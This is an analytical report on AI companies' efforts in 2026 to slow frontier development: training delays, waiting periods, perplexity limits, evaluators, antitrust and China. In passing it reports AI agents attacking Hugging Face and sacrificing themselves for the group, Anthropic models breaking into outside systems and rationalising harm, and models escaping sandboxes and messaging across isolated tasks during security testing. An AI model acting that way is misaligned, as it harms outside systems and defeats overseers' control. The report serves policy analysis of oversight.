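Anthropic had planned to start the pretraining run in November and will now start it in January at the earliest. Only that run has to wait. Researchers can still run experiments, look for better training methods and use reinforcement learning to improve models that Anthropic has already pretrained.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no safety or security incident caused the delay. The delay gives the security staff six more weeks before there are new weights to steal. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to judge without knowing how serious the issues were.

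Rojas reports that the 100 or more technical staff now moving to safety and security work come from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). In six weeks, 100 people can do about 11 person-years of work. Losing them may slow capabilities research less than one would expect. If Anthropic had 1,000 people on this research (an invented figure) and moved 100, discoveries would come about 5% more slowly (√0.9 ≈ 0.95) in the simple model used earlier, where labour and chips matter equally. Better methods account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute, so overall progress would slow by 2%, or about a week a year. The slowdown would be larger if the senior leaders among those moving are hard to replace.

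The waiting period applies only to capabilities research with models that advance the frontier. In the first 14 days, staff can still use a new model for safety research, and they can use older models for anything. Anthropic's staff waited one day for Mythos Preview in February, so the rule makes the wait nearly two weeks longer.

Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier. The 14 days also begin only when training ends, and developers' staff sometimes use early versions of a model before then. Unless the rule covers those versions too, researchers could get much of the new model's help without waiting.

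### Why six weeks can cost only three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, ran a simulation of AI progress to estimate how much the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median was only 2–3 days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026).

It predicts a larger effect from waiting periods, and estimates how long they would delay two milestones. The first is AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate AI research. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. If developers kept a 14-day waiting period until then, the first milestone would come about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. A period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by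 about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

A late model costs so little time because researchers keep working without it. They lose only the extra speed it would have given them. If the new model would have made research *g* times as fast, each day without it costs 1 − 1 ÷ *g* days of progress:

| Gain in research speed from the new model | Progress lost if it is 6 weeks late | Progress lost in one 14-day wait | Progress lost in six 14-day waits |
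|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 days | 1 day | 8 days |
| 50% | 14 days | 5 days | 28 days |
| 100% | 21 days | 7 days | 42 days |

This is much cruder than the group's simulation, but it shows that the estimates depend on how much the next model would speed up research. A loss of 2–3 days implies a speedup of only 5% to 8%. If the model made research 50% faster, the same delay would set the developer back two weeks.

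A run that starts late can also make up some of the delay. If methods and the supply of chips keep improving at the rates given earlier, a run that starts six weeks later has about 26% more effective compute per day. A run planned for 90 days would then take 71, so the model would arrive 23 days late instead of 42. Anthropic could instead train for the full 90 days and get a better model than it had planned.

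A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model, and later models should contribute more to research than today's do. If each model brings a 50% gain, the developer loses 28 days over six waits, which matches the group's figure of four weeks for white-collar work. The match is partly luck, since both the 50% and the six waits are made up.

A waiting period also limits how fast recursive self-improvement can go. If each model has to wait 14 days before it can help build the next, a developer can build at most 26 successive models a year. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the limit is four to six. The rule slows progress only a little while new generations take months to build, but much more if they start to take days.

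Lifland describes the delays from waiting periods as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. The estimate for a 60-to-90-day waiting period generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A rule that covered only major new models would cause less delay. The delay would also be shorter if AI turned out to contribute little to research, because researchers would then lose little by waiting. If only Anthropic waits, a rival that doesn't may reach the milestones first.

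### The case for small steps

The AI Futures Project calls the effect of the 14-day rule "non-negligible" and considers the rule useful practice. Anthropic will have to decide, for example, whether a model that finds bugs in training software is doing safety work or capabilities research. It will also have to stop busy researchers from using the best tool available, and will learn how much that slows them down. A company that has handled these problems for two weeks at a time will be better prepared to handle them for three months. Amodei has called the rule an experiment and said the period may get longer.

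The measures are also a signal to rivals and legislators. "A six-week delay is very substantial", Amodei wrote, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of 2–3 days because the two figures measure different losses. By the rough calculation earlier, a lasting six-week lag could lower Anthropic's revenue by up to 16%, even if its research has hardly slowed. So the delay may be a real sacrifice for Anthropic while giving the world very little extra time.

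Amodei presents the measures as first steps towards following the law he proposes, and hopes to formalise them. This could set a useful precedent, because once one company follows a rule, rivals will find it harder to tell Congress that the rule is unworkable. But the precedent might also be weak, because if 14 days becomes normal, companies could treat it as the reasonable standard and 90 days as extreme.

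Practice seems the best of these reasons because, unlike the signal and the precedent, it matters even if no other developer follows.

### How much time would be enough?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrects the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then give the world 84 more days.

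Häggström gets 84 days by assuming, in Anthropic's favour, that no progress happens during the waits. Researchers will keep working with the previous model, so the gain is probably smaller. The AI Futures Project's figure of four weeks is a third of his, which strengthens his complaint.

Häggström also objects on moral grounds. Amodei wants waiting periods of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt them unless competitors do the same. Häggström holds that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He thinks Anthropic should stop altogether.

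Stopping alone might not gain much more time than the measures Häggström ridicules. If the nearest rival were three months behind and kept its pace, a complete stop by Anthropic would postpone the danger by about three months, close to his figure of 84 days. The better argument for stopping is that it might change what the rival does. Häggström supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". If a leading developer shut down its research because it thought the work too dangerous, it would certainly get governments' attention, but nobody knows whether they would then stop the other developers.

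Mowshowitz objects to the measures' assumption that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. In his view, Amodei has to believe this but asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that caution and safeguards will be enough for superintelligence.

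The dispute is mostly about how much time safety requires. Security work can take a known amount of time. If Anthropic needs six weeks to secure the servers that will hold the new weights, a six-week delay is enough. But alignment work has no foreseeable end date. The AI Futures Project thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and it would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China.

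In the invented example of a developer whose safety work halves the risk each year, four extra weeks would reduce a 50% risk to about 47%, and five extra months would reduce it to about 37%. Anyone who thinks the risk starts that high will find 14 days absurdly short, but someone who thinks it is already low and depends mostly on careful work could reasonably find the measures proportionate.

### OpenAI stopped first

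OpenAI had already slowed its training and research in the summer of 2026, with measures that went further in some ways. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers if the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other work case by case.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold that day, while staff did smaller training runs to check how the models behaved. The company moved the paused Astra work to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

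Each week of this probably slowed OpenAI more than a week's delay in pretraining slows Anthropic, because it took AI agents away from researchers. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, the estimate for Anthropic based on METR's work, a company that lost all AI help for two weeks would lose about six days of progress. OpenAI lost only part of that help, but it also lost two weeks of training.

OpenAI was partly following its own *Preparedness Framework*, which covers Critical models even if the company never plans to release them. In September the company went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

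OpenAI had resumed frontier training by 23 October. If its largest run waited until then, it was on hold for at least nine weeks, longer than the delay Anthropic has planned. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that OpenAI moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between supposedly isolated tasks. This is good evidence that the time was useful, since OpenAI found holes in its defences before relying on them.

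### Anthropic's unannounced summer pause

Anthropic had also paused some training that summer, after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. For several weeks, it stopped training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks), according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). It needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test systems. It also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly stopped its own.

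Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Pretraining researchers also took on security work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had rationalised their actions, and they had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

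Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pauses on 31 August. Shortly before, the company had argued that a developer with adequate safeguards had no immediate need to pause.

In these cases, accidents forced the developers to slow down. A developer whose models have just broken into someone else's computers would have to fix its systems even if it wanted to race. Anthropic's November measures are more unusual because the company says no incident prompted them.

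Comparable cases are hard to find before 2026 or at other companies. No leading developer stopped training in response to the open letter of March 2023. In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a pause, and the company kept building on GPT-4. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers do not appear to have announced that they were delaying training for safety reasons. The day before Amodei's essay came out, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in Gemini's abilities to self-improvement, according to Constantin.

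### Telling a slowdown from a late schedule

Outsiders are unlikely to notice a training pause that a company doesn't announce. A data centre uses about as much electricity for experiments as for pretraining, so its electricity use is unlikely to reveal the pause. Public test scores can't reveal a delay of a few days either, since even with private scores METR could only roughly estimate Anthropic's acceleration.

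Outsiders may doubt a pause even when a developer announces it. Liu's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *OpenAI pauses frontier model training for two weeks*, described readers' suspicions about OpenAI's August announcement. Some asked what evidence could show outsiders that the company had met its own safety standards. Another wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a disappointing training run. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so customers could not point to a missing product as evidence of the pause.

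OpenAI's finances leave the question open. Its revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed. A company in that position has strong reasons both to keep training and to find a respectable explanation if training goes badly.

There is better evidence that the August slowdown was real. Before OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. The attack on Hugging Face was public, and the October account describes specific repairs. OpenAI also cut off its researchers' agents, which a failed training run would not have required.

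The case was less clear in September, when Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was straining the company's chips so badly that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that can't serve its customers may have to cut back on training anyway, so a pause then would be weak evidence of caution.

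OpenAI has since decided to publish how its models' perplexity scores changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and outsiders could use the scores to look for a slowdown because they should improve more slowly if a developer slows its pretraining. But the scores would miss much of the progress that comes from reinforcement learning, and outsiders would have to trust that OpenAI had included its best models.

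People with access to a company's records could learn much more. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who get roughly the same access as employees. For the pretraining delay, they could look for a plan that was written before the decision to delay and gives November as the start date. They could also check whether the data, software and chips were ready by then. If any of these weren't ready, the run would have been late anyway. For the waiting period, they could check the logs to see who used a new model in its first 14 days, and for what.

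They could also find out how Anthropic used the chips reserved for the run in the meantime. If it used them for safety research or left them idle, it gave up some progress. If it used them for capabilities experiments or more reinforcement learning, it mainly changed the order of its work, as the LessWrong commenter suspected.

Anthropic's decision in January will be easier to judge if the company says what it wanted to achieve. In the summer, its reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could return. For the pretraining run, Amodei has said only that the company must be satisfied with its progress. If Anthropic extends the delay because a specific safeguard is unfinished, that would be strong evidence that the delay is deliberate. Starting in January with many more chips than it had in November would be weaker evidence, because a company waiting for new hardware would do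 the same.

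## What stands in the way of slowing down together

Leaders of AI companies often say they would slow down if their rivals did. The claim is easy to make, because a company doesn't have to act on it while its rivals keep going. But it may be sincere, since a developer that slows down alone can lose customers and staff while doing little to delay dangerous AI. Some obstacles to a joint slowdown are technical, some are legal, and some come from disagreement about whether it would help.

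### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders and joined by every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not, though two months later all three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

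In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. That year's models couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to fix their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but developers could have spent the time securing their computers and working out how to check each other's promises. Neither task required powerful models, and developers still lack good answers to both problems.

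The next big appeal came from inside the companies in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,134 employees, asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees asked for less than the 2023 signatories had, because they wanted the world to be able to slow down but did not demand that anyone do so immediately.

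Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed his call. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between competing laboratories, but noted that there was still pressure from elsewhere to accelerate. Nobody seems to have reported a similar endorsement from Zuckerberg or any Chinese developer.

The endorsements are weak evidence of what the three men would do. Musk called for a pause in 2023 and started xAI the same month, and Hassabis had already said he would support a pause only if everyone joined. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. That is a stronger position than Hassabis's, but OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to lower its safeguards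 if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

One of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

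The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei was alarmed by how the agents worked together, with some sacrificing themselves so that the group could succeed. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not explain how he arrived at those figures. Because other companies, including Anthropic, had seen similar but milder incidents, he urged every developer to act as if this one had happened to it.

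He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside experts lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
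3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. The measures Anthropic has since adopted by itself will probably provide a few extra weeks.

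One of those measures gives a rough idea of what companies lose by failing to coordinate. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants for everyone would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by two and a half to four months more than Anthropic's 14-day period would.

### Agreeing on what to measure

Companies that want to share a limit need a measure they can all use. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity. Developers would promise not to go beyond an agreed score until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone" (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*).

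A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To calculate perplexity, testers take the probabilities *p* that the model gave to the tokens that really did come next in a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If the model always gives the right token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were guessing among four equally likely options. Better prediction lowers perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

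OpenAI published its own models' perplexity scores for the first time, and Stanciuc reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Ordinary perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so OpenAI must have used a different scale, perhaps a logarithm. On this scale, a drop of about 0.2 separates the first fluent chatbots from models that solve open problems in mathematics. A limit that was wrong by 0.02 would therefore be off by about a tenth of that progress.

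Perplexity has advantages as a basis for limits. Testers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, without deciding how dangerous a model is. It also falls predictably as computing power increases, as the 2020 work on scaling laws showed, so a developer could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross the limit. A limit on dangerous abilities gives less warning, because nobody knows exactly which abilities a larger model will have.

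However, perplexity doesn't capture most of what developers gain after pretraining, so a limit on it alone would have had little effect on the faster progress that came with reasoning models. Developers can also make a model more useful by giving it better tools or more time to think. Pachocki wants the limits to include "other measurements", but has not said what they should be.

Developers would also need to measure perplexity in the same way. Suppose two models each give a phrase a total probability of 1 in 64. If one model splits the phrase into two tokens and the other into three, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although they predicted the phrase equally well. Developers can fix this by calculating perplexity per character instead of per token. Cheating is harder to prevent. Companies normally want to do well on tests, but under a limit they would want their models to look *less* capable.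 A developer could submit an early version of its model, or choose the kinds of test text it had left out of the training data. To prevent this, an outsider would have to choose the texts, keep them secret and run the test on the finished model.

Pachocki did not propose a value for the first limit or say when it should take effect. He wants an industry standard to settle both, along with the milestone that developers must reach before going further. He expects that AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. This is a good reason to agree on limits quickly, but a new method might change how perplexity relates to what a model can do, and the limit would need revising.

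The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Lifland thinks this is more promising than Amodei's plan to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Counting chips is easier than measuring a model's dangers, and a cap doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe. But better methods would gradually weaken the cap. If methods kept improving 3× a year, companies could do nine times as much with the same computing power after two years.

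### Checking that rivals comply

A developer that keeps to an agreed limit while its rivals secretly break it is worse off than it would be with no agreement. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. Amodei wants them to report incidents and to assess both a company's models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside some banks.

Bank supervisors have legal powers that AI evaluators lack. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research, the company could refuse METR's requests and redact the report. Even legal powers may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Evaluators who see a broken promise need to be able to report it to someone with the power to act.

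Rivals also have to find out whether a company is following the rules, but without learning its secrets. This is easiest when whether the company followed a rule is a yes-or-no question. For example, an evaluator could confirm from computer logs that nobody used a new model for capabilities research in its first 60 days, without revealing anything about the model. It would be much harder to confirm that a company had taken "adequate time" to make a model safe, because evaluators could disagree about what is adequate and could not publish all their evidence.

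Some companies may also choose lenient evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring properly accredited ones, but the question is a good one, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it. Governments could reduce this problem by licensing evaluators and assigning them to companies.

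### Would an agreement be legal?

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company). They claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

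US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to delay better products could easily count as one. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that would reduce pollution, and the carmakers settled the case by promising not to conspire in this way. AI companies would argue that their agreement served safety instead of harming it, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. In that case, a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering is dangerous. The court held that an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

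The subscribers still have to show that the companies agreed to something. Chief executives can praise the same essay without making a deal, and a company may slow down on its own. But telling rivals "we will slow down if you do" is closer to an offer than most public statements are. Antitrust law therefore discourages companies from making promises with clear terms, the kind that would be most useful for coordination.

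*AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. The usual worry about exemptions is that competitors allowed to discuss one subject will start to discuss prices. Guidance would tell companies which discussions regulators consider acceptable, but it would not stop customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. Nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI.

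Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a deal between companies to slow down, but not to a slowdown that a government imposes. Companies could therefore avoid most of the problem by asking for a law. Competitors can legally lobby the government together, and if Congress required all of them to wait 60 days, each would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement.

### The argument about China

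A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the White House made competition with China central to its 2025 AI plan, which described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance".

Chinese developers want to build very capable AI. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence. The Chinese government's priorities are less clear. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, including a 70% adoption rate for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Those targets suggest that the government cares at least as much about using AI as about being first to AGI.

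The best public Chinese model was about three months behind the best American ones in early December 2026, and Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months at most. People usually answer the argument about China by saying that a country with a lead can use some of it to work on safety. If American developers worked at 80% of their normal pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would shrink by a fifth of a month every month, so a six-month lead would last two and a half years. At half the normal pace, it would last a year. Either way, Chinese developers would catch up once the slowdown had delayed the Americans by six months, so the Americans can spread the delay over a longer period but can't make it longer than their lead without being overtaken.

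This allows some of the proposals but not others. The 60-to-90-day waiting period would use up about 3.5 to 5 months, which is more than the three-month gap between public models but less than Amodei's range. A slowdown of several years is impossible on these assumptions unless China slows down too.

The lead might last longer than the arithmetic implies, because Chinese developers learn from American models and research and would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. Export controls could extend the lead further, if Moonshot is right that losing access to chips abroad would slow the company down. Theft of model weights could end the lead overnight, so better security for them may do more than any other single measure to make a slowdown feasible.

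People also disagree about why the lead matters. Who builds AI first matters a great deal if the main danger is that an authoritarian government will use it to dominate others. It matters much less if the main danger is that nobody can control the AI, and in that case hurrying to beat China would only bring the danger closer. Amodei takes both dangers seriously, so he wants both talks with China and strict controls on chip exports. The controls may make China less willing to agree to anything, though the United States could also offer to loosen them in exchange for an agreement.

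The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Both had also signed a declaration on AI safety with other countries at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Neither agreement limits what anyone may build. A treaty that set such limits would need inspections, and inspectors could count chips and large data centres much more easily than they could check for better algorithms.

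### Do the conditions for cooperation hold?

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were all working with OpenAI at the time, studied this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. A small formula shows how the conditions fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a rival will slow down, and suppose that a company gets *A* if both slow down, *B* if it slows down alone, *C* if it races while the rival slows down, and *D* if both race. Slowing down is the better choice if

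*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *pC* + (1 − *p*)*D*

With made-up values of 10, 2, 8 and 4 for *A* to *D*, the company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If racing alone would get the company 6 instead of 8, that threshold falls to about 33%. If it would get 12, the company should race however likely its rival is to slow down.

| Condition | Effect in the formula | In December 2026 |
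|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises *p* | Weak: companies have rewritten their promises, and outsiders can check little |
| Shared upside | Raises *A* | Fairly strong: several leaders want more time for safety work |
| Low exposure | Raises *B* | Mixed: leads are short, but lost sales hurt companies with large fixed payments |
| Low advantage | Lowers *C* | Weak: recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one |
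| Shared downside | Lowers *D* | Stronger since the Hugging Face attack, though leaders disagree about how bad a race would be |

The advantage a company gains by racing while others slow down is the most worrying of these obstacles, because it will probably grow. A company that cheated on an agreement in 2019 could have gained a few months on its rivals. If AI comes to do most AI research, the same head start might become impossible to overcome. This suggests that companies would find it easier to reach an agreement now than in a year or two, even though the danger will be more obvious by then.

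The proposals above would improve different conditions. Evaluators could raise trust, because each company would know more about what the others were doing. A legal penalty for breaking a speed limit would reduce the gain from racing alone. A law that covered every American developer would also reduce their exposure to one another, since none would have to slow down first, but it would do little about their exposure to Chinese rivals.

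So far, companies have mostly cooperated on safety in ways that don't require slowing down. They have published safety frameworks, shared some research and agreed on common tests. Each of these is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up part of its lead, so success with them is only modest evidence that a joint slowdown would work.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

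The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which are described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Staff monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use, and make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
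- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but none of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

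People who back the accord disagree about whether it is enough. Zuckerberg called it "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Amodei used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and did not sign, treated the matter as largely settled and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls were evidently not enough in that case. The accord's board committee is meant to prevent executives from ignoring such warnings, but it will only work if directors are willing to overrule the chief executive.

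The accord still helps coordination a little. It gets direct rivals to meet regularly with the government's approval, and Meta and xAI, which have said little about slowing down, have now accepted outside evaluation in principle. It also leaves open the possibility that Congress will later turn the measures into law. For now, the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, the vice president said on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

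### The law Amodei wants

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the US government regulate advanced AI models much as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block an unsafe release. He expected Congress to take several years to act, and he worried that even the policies then under discussion were at least a year behind the technology.

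By November he wanted the law to cover what companies do before release as well. Amodei outlined five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test every frontier model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
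- **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier developers would have to give them roughly the same access as employees.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until their safety and security had improved to match.

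Only the speed limit and the capability thresholds would necessarily slow development, but officials could not enforce either without the other three. The speed limit is probably the easiest to apply, because evaluators can check dates and computer logs. The thresholds require someone to judge how much safety is enough. Lifland supports letting the government block models but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable, because no one can measure these risks well today. Amodei wants a clearly defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic's experience with the Fable order in June must have strengthened his concern about such decisions.

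### Pace, pause or carry on

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan would help but is much too weak. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland writes that American developers should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. Even then, he writes, they should go as slowly as they can without losing, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down.

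The two sides differ mainly over how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks a year or two more could make a great difference. The AI Futures Project expects to need many years, and it doubts that AI companies can greatly shorten that time by having AI do the safety research. If the AI Futures Project is right, the American lead is far too short and an agreement with China is essential. If Amodei is right, a slowdown among American companies might be enough, as long as they could extend their lead to cover it.

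A pause would also limit the time for talks. If the United States paused with a six-month lead and China kept going, negotiators would have about six months before Chinese developers caught up. The first US–Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles, in 1972, took two and a half years to negotiate. The two governments might move faster if both were frightened, but the schedule would still be tight. Under an agreement, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose commercial and military secrets, and people would wait longer for the benefits of AI. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

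A coordinated slowdown has some organised public support. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

Sacks rejects both plans. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using regulation to protect itself from competitors. The charge has some merit, because fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If risk assessments, audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $500 million. A joint slowdown could also help established companies by letting them sell each model for longer before paying to develop a better one.

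The charge applies less well to the speed limit, because a rule that covers only models that advance the frontier restricts the leading companies and lets their followers catch up. If Anthropic wanted to keep rivals out, it would do better to ask for a costly licence that every developer needed. Congress could answer much of the objection by exempting developers whose models are well behind the best. It would still have to deal with open-weight models that are only a few months behind, which make it hard to separate small competitors from dangerous ones.

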